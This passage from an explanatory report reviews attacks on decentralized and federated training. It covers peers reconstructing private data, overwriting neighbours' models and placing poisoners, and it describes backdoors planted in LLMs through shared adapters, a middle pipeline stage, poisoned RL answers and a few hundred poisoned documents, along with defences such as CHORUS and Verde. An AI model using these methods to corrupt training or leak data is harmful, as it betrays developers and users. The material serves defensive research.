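Ana has no link to Chloe but can still work out Chloe's value. Ben sends Ana 3 in the first round and, if nobody trains again before the next exchange, 5 in the second. Ana knows that 5 is the average of three values, so they add up to 15. Subtracting Ben's 3 and her own 12 leaves 0, which is Chloe's value.

In *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) turned this reasoning into a general attack. Every message gives the attacker an equation in the other nodes' private values, and with enough equations the attacker can solve for many of those values. Each round of training adds new unknowns, so the attack on real training also assumes that gradients stay similar over time. Once the attacker has a node's gradient, gradient inversion can recover the data used to compute it.

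In tests on real and artificial networks, a single attacker could often reconstruct data from many nodes, some several links away. The attacker follows the protocol throughout, but must know the network's layout and mixing weights. El Mrini and colleagues also simplified the problem by giving each node only one record. Secure aggregation among neighbours may not stop the attack, because it can succeed even when the attacker receives messages from only one neighbour.

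### Whether peers are safer than a server

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, concluded that peer-to-peer learning offered no security advantage over federated learning. Many advocates had claimed that removing the server improves privacy, often without testing it. To test the claim, the researchers trained image models on several networks, including a 36-node grid in which each node had four neighbours and a 32-member social network.

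Researchers have found that both sparse and dense networks leak information, for different reasons. In a sparse network, a node's model mostly reflects its own and its neighbours' data. In a chain of five users, for example, the first user receives the second user's update with a weight of 1/2, but the fifth user's with a weight of only 1/54. Until the models converge, a neighbour can therefore tell who was in a node's training data more accurately than a federated client could from the shared average.

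Adding links spreads information more evenly but gives each node access to more individual models. An attacker with links to all of a victim's neighbours can calculate the model the victim had at the start of a round, then subtract it from the model the victim sends next to get the victim's gradient. A federated server without secure aggregation has the same information.

Secure aggregation is easier to defeat without a central server, because an attacker who controls two nodes can obtain two totals that differ only by the victim's update.

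Whether removing the server improves privacy depends on whom the participants fear. A peer always sees more than an ordinary federated client, who receives only averages. With enough links, a peer can see as much as a federated server, but never more. Pasquini and colleagues assumed that attackers could choose their neighbours, because existing systems seldom prevent it. A fixed network could keep any one node from seeing everything, but whoever assigned the links would gain some of the power that the design was meant to remove. Pasquini and colleagues accept that linking only to trusted people can help, but El Mrini and colleagues show that a more distant node can exploit the information that trusted neighbours pass on.

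Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, reached the opposite conclusion for a different protocol. Instead of averaging models, the nodes solve one joint training problem in which neighbours must end up with the same model. An attacker sees how gradients change between rounds and the sums of several nodes' gradients, but not individual gradients. Yu and colleagues proved that this protocol leaks no more information than central federated learning. In their experiments, it leaked less from deep neural networks and about the same amount from a simpler statistical model.

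Their proof covers eavesdroppers and curious nodes that follow the protocol, but not nodes that send false messages. The centralised design they compare against reveals every participant's gradient, which secure aggregation would hide. A survey by Li and colleagues, which shares two authors with this work, found that few peer-to-peer projects use secure aggregation. So the result is compatible with the findings of Pasquini and colleagues, and does not mean that gossip averaging is private.

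### Overwriting a neighbour's model

A dishonest peer can also control a neighbour's model. Suppose Ana wants to set Ben's value to 20 in the first round. Ben will average his own 3, Chloe's 0 and whatever Ana sends, so she sends 3 × 20 − 3 − 0 = 57. To do the same to Dev, whose value is 9, she sends him 51. By contrast, a federated client can send only one update, which affects everyone through the same average.

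If the nodes signed their messages, Ben and Dev could compare them and discover that Ana had sent two different values, as in the generals problem. But they would have to show each other the models they had received, which reduces privacy.

In *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso, 2023), the same three researchers tested whether a robust averaging rule would prevent these attacks. Under this rule, called self-centred clipping, each node limits how far a neighbour's model can move its own. Eight honest users and one attacker trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. In one attack, the attacker replaced everyone's model with a useless one. In the other, the attacker cut off a single victim by cancelling out what the victim's neighbours sent.

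| Network | Accuracy with no attack | Everyone's model replaced | One user cut off: the victim | One user cut off: the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, four neighbours each | 87.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 49.4% |
| Dumbbell, two loosely joined groups | 80.8% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 35.3% |

An accuracy of 9.8% is no better than guessing among ten digits. Clipping slowed the first attack but did not stop it, and the attacker controlled every model within 150 of the 300 training rounds. These are worst-case results, because the attacker knew every message in the network. Raynal and colleagues concede that an attacker is very unlikely to know this much in practice, although one with links to everyone would come close.

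They also argue that peer-to-peer learning can never resist dishonest participants better than federated learning. If the server limits the size of updates, one client among n has at most a 1/n share of the result. In a ring, a node has a one-third share of each neighbour's average, however large the ring is. In a test with nine users, adding links between the honest ones reduced the damage from an attack designed to push their models apart. Linking everyone to everyone reduces the attacker's share to 1/n, but the number of messages grows with n² instead of n. The attacker can still send each user a different model, and in a fully connected test this did more harm than the equivalent attack on a federated system.

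The argument depends on the server being honest. A malicious server can replace every client's model in one round, while a peer with few links can directly change only its neighbours' models. Peer-to-peer learning therefore removes one very powerful party but weakens protection against other participants.

It may also affect accuracy and speed. Medjadji, Leduc and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized vs Decentralized Federated Learning*, simulated both designs on handwritten digits, with every peer linked to every other:

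| Participants | Central: accuracy and time | Peer-to-peer: accuracy and time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.5%, 18 minutes | 97.8%, 43 minutes |
| 8 | 89.8%, 22 minutes | 97.2%, 31 minutes |

The study included no attacks, so it provides no evidence about security. The accuracy gap is surprising because a fully connected network that takes a plain average should produce the same model as a server averaging the same updates. The gap probably comes from how the simulator ran the two designs, not from removing the server.

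### Where attackers do most damage

An attacker's position matters in a peer network, unlike in a federated project, where all clients have the same position relative to the server. Taking over the best-connected nodes is not necessarily the most effective attack, because these nodes are often close together and several attackers may influence the same neighbours.

*Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to place a group of attackers who poison their own training data. Its method first spreads the attackers out by assigning each node a surrounding region and picking attackers whose regions overlap as little as possible. With 100 nodes and 5 attackers, each region has about 20 nodes. A second step can move attackers to other nodes, balancing distance against how central each node is.

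This combined method did the most damage in most of the networks tested. Choosing the most central nodes worked well in small networks but generally became less effective as they grew. Piaseczny and colleagues report that the combined method improved the attack's performance by 14.5% to 46.2%, and by up to 678.6% in some cases. A relative gain as large as 678.6% suggests that the placement used for comparison did little harm. The honest nodes used no defence and the attackers could choose any position, so the results show which placements are most dangerous but not how often attackers could achieve them. Still, the results suggest that protecting only the most central nodes would leave much of a large network exposed.

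### Stopping a backdoor as it spreads

Honest peers can also spread an attack without knowing it. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* with 16 nodes, each with three neighbours. The nodes jointly adapted a language model over 24 rounds by exchanging low-rank adapters, the small sets of extra weights described earlier. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic".

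For about ten rounds, the honest nodes' models behaved almost normally. Their refusals then rose sharply, even though the nodes had never trained on a poisoned example. Each had absorbed part of the backdoor by averaging and passed it on. By the end, the attacker's neighbours refused 48–63% of requests containing the trigger, depending on the model and dataset.

The researchers' defence, CHORUS, lets each node test an adapter before averaging it. It does not need to know the attacker's trigger. The first test has three steps:

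1. The node writes prompts containing three example requests and answers. One example request includes an unusual word chosen by the node, and its answer is a refusal.
2. Each prompt ends with a new request containing the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal more readily than a clean one.
3. All the nodes that received the adapter share their results, and they reject it if most of them saw refusals on more than 25% of prompts.

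The second test checks whether the adapter has memorised a refusal. The node replaces the refusal in the prompt with a helpful answer, collects phrases that the adapter keeps producing and pools them with those found by the other recipients. It then measures how much more likely each phrase becomes when the prompt includes it as an example. The increase is small for an adapter that has already memorised the phrase, but large for the node's own adapter.

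For one refusal, this change was 1.07 for the recipients' own adapters and −0.08 for the attacker's, on a logarithmic scale of probability. That gives the attacker's adapter a ratio of about −0.07, and a node rejects any adapter with a ratio below 0.1. Attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024. Most honest ratios were near 1, but the lowest was 0.110, close enough to the threshold that other models might need a different one.

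Biswas and colleagues tested two models on two collections of instructions, with three runs of each combination:

| Model and data | Triggered requests refused, no defence | With CHORUS | Honest adapters wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 48.2% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly-15k | 53.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly-15k | 60.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

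The first two percentage columns are averages for the attacker's neighbours over the last three rounds. CHORUS rejected every poisoned adapter in every round. It also rejected a few honest ones, about as often as when the nodes knew who the attacker was. On Llama-2 with Alpaca, each test alone would have missed 8–10% of the poisoned adapters. An earlier detector, which looks for adapters that differ from the rest, rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the poisoned ones.

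The researchers also tried CHORUS against two and three attackers, an attacker that averaged its neighbours' adapters to look more normal, and one that trained specifically to pass the first test. CHORUS caught them all, but the researchers ran each variation only once, on Llama-2 with Alpaca. The last attacker would have passed the first test when the nodes rechecked it in round 15, but the second test caught it.

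Biswas and colleagues assume that most of each node's neighbours are honest. In the runs with several attackers, no honest node had more than one attacker among its three neighbours. If two of an attacker's three neighbours were accomplices, they could outvote the honest one in the first test. Someone who could join under several names and choose neighbours could arrange this. The honest neighbour would still have the second test, but that test is weak in the early rounds because it needs time to collect phrases.

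All the experiments used backdoors that cause refusals. A backdoor that produced false medical advice, for example, would not trigger the first test, and nobody has shown that the second would catch it. Training with CHORUS also took three to four times as long. To test its neighbours' adapters, each node must run them, which requires the same access to individual models that an attacker needs to extract private data.

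## Training large models across many sites

Federated and peer-to-peer projects usually train fairly small models on machines that already hold the data. Training a large language model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and at that scale hardware failures are routine. Spreading the chips over several sites can limit the damage from each failure, but only if the other sites can keep training when one fails.

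### Why one failure stops a run

In ordinary data-parallel training, every machine needs the average of all the updates before it can start the next step. If one update never arrives, all the machines wait. Operators therefore save the state of the run regularly, keep spare machines ready and restart from the last saved state when something breaks. Training stops during the restart, and the run loses the work done since the last save.

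Restarts become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip runs for an average time T between failures, a cluster of N chips has a failure about every T/N. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. That is roughly one interruption for every six years of chip time. At the same rate, a cluster of a million chips would be interrupted about every three minutes.

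### Many local steps and one outer update

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets sites work alone for longer. Each site, or learner, has a full copy of the model and its own share of the training text. A round has four steps:

1. Every learner starts from the same weights, θ, and trains alone for a set number of steps.
2. Each learner m calculates how far its weights have moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, where θₘ stands for its weights after those steps.
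3. The learners exchange these differences, often in compressed form, and average them.
4. An outer update moves the shared weights:

θ_new = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M)/M,

where M is the number of learners and α sets the size of the outer step. Suppose one of the model's weights starts at 2.0 and two learners move it to 1.4 and 1.8. The differences are 0.6 and 0.2, with an average of 0.4. If α is 1, the new value is 1.6, the same as in federated averaging with equal clients. If α is 0.65, the new value is 1.74. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one and gives a much better model than plain averaging.

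According to Epoch AI, learners in the original experiments could take up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality. But the loss grows with the number of learners. Going from one learner to eight has about the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 learners would need six times as much compute as a central run to produce an equally good model.

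A later version, SparseLoCo, compresses the exchange heavily. It divides most of the differences into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, or 146 times fewer. The learner keeps whatever it did not send in a store, e, and adds most of it to the next round's difference:

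sent = Q(Top-k(βe + Δ)), and e_new = βe + Δ − sent,

where Top-k picks the largest values, Q rounds them to 2 bits and β is slightly below 1. A small change that keeps recurring therefore builds up in the store until it is large enough to send.

*Import AI 418* (Clark, 2025) describes DiLoCoX, a variant for larger models that splits the model itself across machines and can train a model with 107 billion weights. But fewer exchanges do not by themselves make a run more resilient. Standard DiLoCo still waits for every learner at the end of each round, just as the national laboratories' server waited for the slowest supercomputer.

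### Continuing without the failed site

Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes this wait (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). It divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronises one at each step. A central program, the syncer, collects that fragment from the learners that are ready and applies the outer update. It can proceed with a minimum number of learners, which was one in most experiments, but waits briefly for slower ones when there is time to spare. The learners keep training during synchronisation. A learner that has been unavailable for a long time copies the current state from a healthy one and rejoins.

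The researchers simulated clusters in which each chip failed once a year on average, and measured goodput, the share of allocated machine time spent on useful training steps. They compared their design with a single group of chips, with and without elasticity, the ability to drop the failed part and continue training on the rest after a short pause.

| Simulated chips | Time between failures | One group, not elastic | One elastic group | 8 learners | 16 learners |
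|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

With 16 learners, a failure interrupts only a sixteenth of the cluster. A cluster of 2.4 million chips therefore has about the same goodput (86%) as a single elastic group one-sixteenth the size, with 150,000 chips (88%). The assumed failure rate per chip is nearly six times the interruption rate in the Llama 3 run, so the advantage would be smaller with more reliable chips.

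The 2.4 million chips were simulated. The researchers generated a schedule of failures by computer, then trained real models on around a thousand chips, shrinking the run whenever a machine was scheduled to fail. A model with 5 billion weights, trained under the schedule for 1.2 million chips, scored an average of 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without failures. The goodput figures therefore come from simulation, while the evidence that failures do little harm to the model comes from real training.

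The researchers also trained a model with 12 billion weights using eight learners spread across the United States. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Google DeepMind (2026) considers relatively achievable with existing connections between data centres. Training was about as fast as with all eight learners in one data centre, while ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison somewhat contrived, because a large project would reserve more bandwidth.

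The simulation draws chip failures at random, so it provides little evidence about failures that share a cause, such as a faulty software update that reaches every learner. The design also makes the weights harder to keep confidential, because each of the eight learners holds a full copy.

### Covenant-72B

Google owned every machine in its experiments, whereas Covenant AI used SparseLoCo to train its Bittensor model on machines belonging to strangers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that anyone could join without approval. But each participant, or peer, was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, data-centre processors that most volunteers could not afford.

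The figure of about 20 peers that Clark gives in *ImportAI 449* is the maximum number of updates that the system combined in a round. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates per round and the system used 16.9 of those updates. At least 70 peer identities contributed at some point. Lidin and colleagues treat 70 as a lower bound because an identity can change hands, but one person could also hold several identities, so there may have been fewer independent participants.

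In each round, peers trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were training 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was about 82%. Spare peers could replace any peers that dropped out. Even so, low participation partway through forced the organisers to lengthen the training schedule to get through the planned amount of text.

The finished model did about as well as older models of similar size from central clusters:

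| Model | Weights | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B (Meta, 2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 |
| K2 Diamond (LLM360) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 |

MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and in HellaSwag a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models had different training data, so the scores do not isolate the effect of training over the internet. Covenant-72B's last phase included instructions, code and mathematics, which may have helped it on MMLU. LLaMA-2 is a modest standard for 2026, though matching it is a large improvement on INTELLECT-1.

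### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis Research opened its training run to people with consumer graphics cards. Its system, Agora, divides a model into consecutive stages, so each contributor needs enough memory for only one stage. Several machines hold copies of each stage. Every 20 steps, these machines average a different 5% of the stage's weights in the background, so covering the whole stage takes 400 steps.

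Avraham and colleagues used Agora to train Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Over those 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times in total, but only about 60 could be connected at once. Of the 612 internet addresses that requested a place, 208 got one. The run was "permissionless" in that nobody needed an invitation, but Pluralis required an approved type of graphics card, a fast connection and plenty of memory.

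A new machine usually starts with out-of-date weights, which would set the others back if they were included in the averaging immediately. For its first 400 steps, the machine only receives averages. For the next 100, it also processes text, but its weights are still left out of the average. At about 50 seconds a step, the 500 steps take nearly seven hours. A run with constant turnover therefore needs spare capacity, and Pluralis deliberately kept extra machines in the stages open to contributors.

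The run continued after many machines left at once near step 40,000. The model's error rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. In a separate incident, one stage lost many machines, which slowed the entire run because all the text has to pass through every stage. Copies within a stage can replace one another, but other stages cannot do that stage's work.

Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a central cluster of H100 chips training a model of similar size. Its training error was slightly higher than that of a central comparison run, which lasted only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison does not show how much compression affected training error.

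To test how much disruption the method could tolerate, Avraham and colleagues deliberately broke averaging rounds while training a smaller model with about 1 billion weights. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed a round, and recovered once the faulty machines were gone. This threshold comes from a single run, so it is only a rough guide for larger models. In the stage of Pluralis-8B that the researchers examined most closely, the machines doing the averaging received 99–100% of the expected data on average.

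### How far behind the frontier

By the common estimate of six operations per weight per token, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Avraham and colleagues report 3.1 × 10²² for Pluralis-8B, about 15 times fewer. Epoch AI based its estimate of a thousandfold gap on internet-trained models that had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations. Covenant-72B falls within that range, so it did not close the gap.

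Twenty peers with eight chips each have 160 chips in total, while Clark puts frontier training runs at tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

The compute used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Epoch AI calculated that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but did not expect it to reach the frontier this decade. It saw the main obstacle as gathering enough machines rather than connecting them. At its peak speed, the volunteer protein-simulation project Folding@home could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is 40 times the total used to train Covenant-72B but still well below the frontier.

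The evidence so far from open networks covers a few dozen participants at a time. The technique may help large companies first, because they already own so many chips that failures are a constant problem.

### The parts that remain central

All three systems still depend on central parts. The last column of this table gives what their designs imply, not the results of tests:

| System | Central part | If it stopped working |
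|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo | The syncer | Learners could keep training, but their copies would drift apart |
| Covenant-72B | The validator, which chooses the updates to combine | Peers would not know which updates to use |
| Covenant-72B | Cloudflare's storage service, where peers post updates | Peers could not exchange updates |
| Pluralis-8B | The Authorizer, which admits machines | Nobody could join, and members' credentials would eventually expire |
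| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis's own machines | Training would stop, because no contributor could run the first or last stage |

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that their run "was not decentralized". Pluralis supplied every machine in the first and last stages, which together had about 30% of the run's rated computing power. It also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages, and only its machines calculated the averages. Agora can tolerate losing some of the machines that do the averaging. In a test with 12 machines, it recovered quickly after four averaging machines in one stage failed.

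Storage was a less obvious common cause of failure for Covenant-72B. Each peer had its own storage account, but all the accounts were with Cloudflare, so an outage there could have cut off every peer at once, even if they were in different countries.

A takeover of the syncer or the Authorizer could do more harm than an outage. Learners in Decoupled DiLoCo overwrite their weights with whatever the syncer sends, so an intruder who controlled the syncer could replace the model at every site. An intruder with the Authorizer's signing key could admit any machine to Agora. Spreading chips across sites does not protect these components, though they are small and easier to guard than thousands of chips.

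### Surviving crashes is not resisting attacks

The system can continue without a machine that crashes and sends nothing, but a malicious machine stays connected and sends false data. The failure tests on Decoupled DiLoCo and Agora involved only machines that slowed down, timed out or disappeared. The 85% threshold therefore means that Agora can manage without about 15% of the expected updates, not that 15% of the participants could safely be dishonest.

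Some features that help training survive crashes would make an attack easier. Decoupled DiLoCo can proceed with an update from a single learner, whereas a defence against dishonest participants needs several honest ones to compare. It also weights each learner's contribution to the average by how much text the learner reports having processed. The formula is tokens × (tokens ÷ steps), so a learner that reported ten times as many tokens in the same number of steps would count 100 times as much. If one of eight otherwise equal learners did this, it would contribute 100/107, or about 93%, of the average. This matters little while one company runs every learner, but the method would be unsafe among strangers without further checks.

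Agora has some protection against outsiders. The Authorizer is meant to reject altered software, and it gives each admitted machine a signed credential, which other machines check before communicating with it. The credential identifies which machine sent a set of weights, but it doesn't show whether the machine computed them honestly. Machines are also programmed to shut down if they fail two of their last three averaging rounds. This rule handles faulty machines, but an attacker who managed to alter the software could remove it.

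Of the three, only Covenant-72B has a built-in check on the updates themselves. Its validator scores each update by its effect on the model's error, and the system rescales updates so that an unusually large one cannot dominate. As with norm clipping, an attacker could still send harmful updates of ordinary size. Good benchmark scores would not rule out a backdoor planted this way.

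## Checking the work of unknown contributors

In an open training run, a stranger's update may be honest work, random numbers from someone who did no training, a copy of another contributor's update, or an attempt to corrupt the model. The organiser could catch the dishonest updates by repeating every calculation and comparing the results, but that would at least double the computation and defeat much of the purpose of using other people's machines. Most systems therefore repeat only part of the work, or test whether an update seems useful without repeating it.

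### How Gauntlet scores contributors

The Covenant-72B run chose its updates with a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe an earlier version, which they used to train a model with 1.2 billion weights. The program that does the scoring, the validator, first tests whether an update improves the model. It measures the model's error on a random sample of training text before and after applying a small part of the update:

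score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where L is the error, θ stands for the current weights, D is the sample, Δ is the peer's update and β is a small step size. If the error falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score.

A peer can get a good score without doing any work, because every peer can see and copy the others' updates. The validator therefore assigns each peer its own text in every round and scores the peer's update twice, once on that text and once on other text. An update usually helps most on the text it was trained on, so an honest peer should tend to score higher on its assigned text. The validator keeps a running tally for each peer, which moves towards 1 when the peer scores higher on its assigned text and towards −1 when it scores lower. A copied update was not trained on the copier's assigned text, so the copier's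 tally should stay near zero.

Scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a peer that always behaves the same way, and in the earlier run the validator had time to compare only five peers per round. It therefore treats each comparison as a match and gives every peer a lasting rating, like a chess player's.

Quick checks cover more of the peers. Each update must arrive on time and in the right format, and the peer must send a few of its model's weights so that the validator can estimate how many steps behind the peer's copy is. A copy more than about three steps behind counts as a failure. Each failure cuts the peer's tally by a quarter, so five in a row reduce it to 24% of its original value.

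Finally, the validator multiplies each peer's rating by its tally and picks the peers with the highest results. It chose 15 peers in the earlier run. The selected updates count equally after rescaling. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues based the rescaling on the updates' median norm.

A peer's payment rises with the square of the gap between its score and the lowest score in the group. Suppose doubling someone's hardware doubles this gap. One identity with all the hardware then earns 2² = 4 units, while two identities with half each earn 1² + 1² = 2 in total. This discourages people from splitting their machines among several identities to earn more, but an attacker who cares more about influencing the model than about money can accept the lower payment.

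Gauntlet also lets peers change their training methods or process extra text if that produces better updates. In the first half of the earlier run, the model learned faster than a centrally trained comparison model, possibly because peers did more work than the organisers asked for. But this freedom means the validator has no single correct result to compare an update with.

The validator also needs checking. Bittensor combines payment scores from several validators, which must put their own tokens at risk. But in the earlier run, the validator with the most tokens at stake chose the updates and supplied the saved model to new peers. A dishonest operator in that position could have favoured an accomplice's updates.

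### Why a useful update can hide a backdoor

Suppose an update lowers the error on ordinary text by 0.003 but also teaches the model to misbehave after a rare trigger. If this backdoor raises the error on text with the trigger by 5, and one text in a million contains it, the average reduction in error falls only from 0.003 to 0.002995. Most samples would not include the trigger. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never appears in the training text.

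The other checks do not solve this problem. An attacker can train on poisoned text as well as the assigned text, and rescaling limits the size of an update without changing its direction. The backdoor would still have to survive averaging with honest updates, so the attack may fail.

Lidin and colleagues did not test such an attack. Their simulations compared an ordinary peer with one that processed twice as much text and one that fell three rounds behind, and Gauntlet ranked the three correctly. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious peers may escape detection, and that one bad update may get through before a peer's rating falls.

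A validator could add behavioural tests like those in CHORUS, a defence that Biswas and colleagues built for peer-to-peer training. CHORUS can also exclude a node that fails repeatedly and test it again later. But its tests check for refusals, so a validator would need different tests for other kinds of backdoor.

### A backdoor from one middle stage

An attacker may not need access to the whole model. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) studied a model divided into consecutive stages, as in Agora, with a different participant running each. They split a 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 into four stages and gave the attacker only the second. The attacker could not read the users' text or the model's answers, because a middle stage receives and sends only lists of numbers.

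Before the joint training began, the attacker prepared a version of its stage that made the model answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger. It then gradually blended this version into the live model while the other participants trained the model on conversations about finance. The model's error on the finance task hardly changed, so an organiser monitoring that error would have seen little wrong.

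The finished model responded safely to 80% of harmful test requests without the trigger, but to only 6% with it. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked in about 60% of cases. When the researchers inserted the whole backdoor at the start instead of gradually, the same safety training erased it.

The experiment used one small model and no defence. The attacker knew the original model and where the stages began and ended, and had sole control of its own stage. In the Pluralis-8B run, averaging between the machines that shared a stage would have diluted one attacker's changes. But the attacker in the experiment held a middle stage, the part of the model that Pluralis opened to strangers.

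### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, contributors can send written answers instead of updates. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), collects several answers to the same question and rewards those with the right format and final result. It then compares each answer with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

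Suppose 3 of 12 answers are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. Training makes every word in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, including anything malicious that a correct answer contains.

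In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested this weakness with four participants, one of them malicious. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems, and tried two defences. The first rejects any answer containing a word fragment that the recipient's own model does not rank among the 50 most likely at that point. The second uses a separate language model to check whether the answer is correct and free of malicious content.

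| What the attacker added | Effect on honest models | Likelihood check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% of answers within 50 training rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| False arithmetic (2 + 2 = 5) | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Models learned it, then unlearned it |
| Code that loads the attacker's software | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
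| Needlessly long reasoning | Answers more than twice as long | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

Together, the defences dealt with every attack except overlong answers, for which Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit. The false arithmetic passed the likelihood check because "5" was already a plausible continuation according to the model's probabilities. The check also works only if everyone has the same model.

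The judge model works with mixed models, but it accepted only about 75% of good honest solutions. A larger judge accepted 96% of them, but it let through 37% of the answers with the planted phrase, compared with about 4% for the original judge. The attackers did not adapt to either defence, and an attacker who adapted might write answers designed to fool the judge.

Attacks were more effective when participants chose their own questions, because one person then supplied every answer to a question and a malicious participant's answers were never compared with honest ones. In this arrangement, the false arithmetic spread almost as well with a smaller share of malicious participants. Assigning the same questions to everyone would therefore be an easy precaution, though it did not prevent the attacks when a quarter of the participants were malicious.

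### A few hundred documents may be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack needs about the same number of poisoned documents in a larger training run, so a small group of attackers can still matter when there is far more honest data. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

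The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, but this didn't make them any safer from the attack. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly.

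A limit on the percentage of dishonest contributors therefore gives less protection as a run grows, because the same percentage allows more poisoned documents. In the Covenant-72B run, each peer processed about 11.8 million tokens per round (30 steps of 192 passages, each with 2,048 tokens). All 250 poisoned documents would have made up less than 4% of the text one peer processed in a single round.

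This comparison does not show that one peer could have planted a backdoor so easily. Souly and colleagues trained their models centrally, whereas the Covenant-72B training run compressed each peer's update and averaged it with others, which may raise the number of documents needed for a backdoor. Their largest model was also less than a fifth the size of Covenant-72B.

Central developers face the same danger when they collect text from the public web, but they can keep the exact text they used and search it later for poisoned examples. In an open run, the organiser knows what text it assigned to a peer, but not what the peer trained on.

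### Having two contributors do the same work

To find out whether a peer used the assigned text, the organiser can give the same job to a second peer. *Verde*, by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), describes a way to settle disagreements without a referee powerful enough to train the model:

1. Two trainers start with the same weights, text and settings. Each sends the referee a short digital fingerprint of its final result.
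2. If the fingerprints differ, the trainers send fingerprints of earlier saved states. The referee finds the first interval in which they diverge.
3. The trainers repeat that interval and save their progress more often, until the referee has narrowed the dispute to one training step and then to one operation within it.
4. The referee carries out that operation and rejects any trainer whose result was wrong.

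If the trainers save 20 states at each level, they repeat at most 1/20 + 1/400 + … of the run, or about 5%. The referee needs about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

The method works only if honest trainers get exactly the same result, which ordinary graphics cards do not guarantee. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of addition on every card. It made training take about 60% longer for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, so two trainers would use about 3.2 times the computation of one ordinary run.

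Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. It would expose a peer that secretly added poisoned text, even if the poison had no visible effect on the model's error. However, if both trainers collude, they can submit the same false result and no dispute arises. Verde also cannot detect poison that was already in the agreed text. Unlike Gauntlet, it does not let contributors improve on the instructions.

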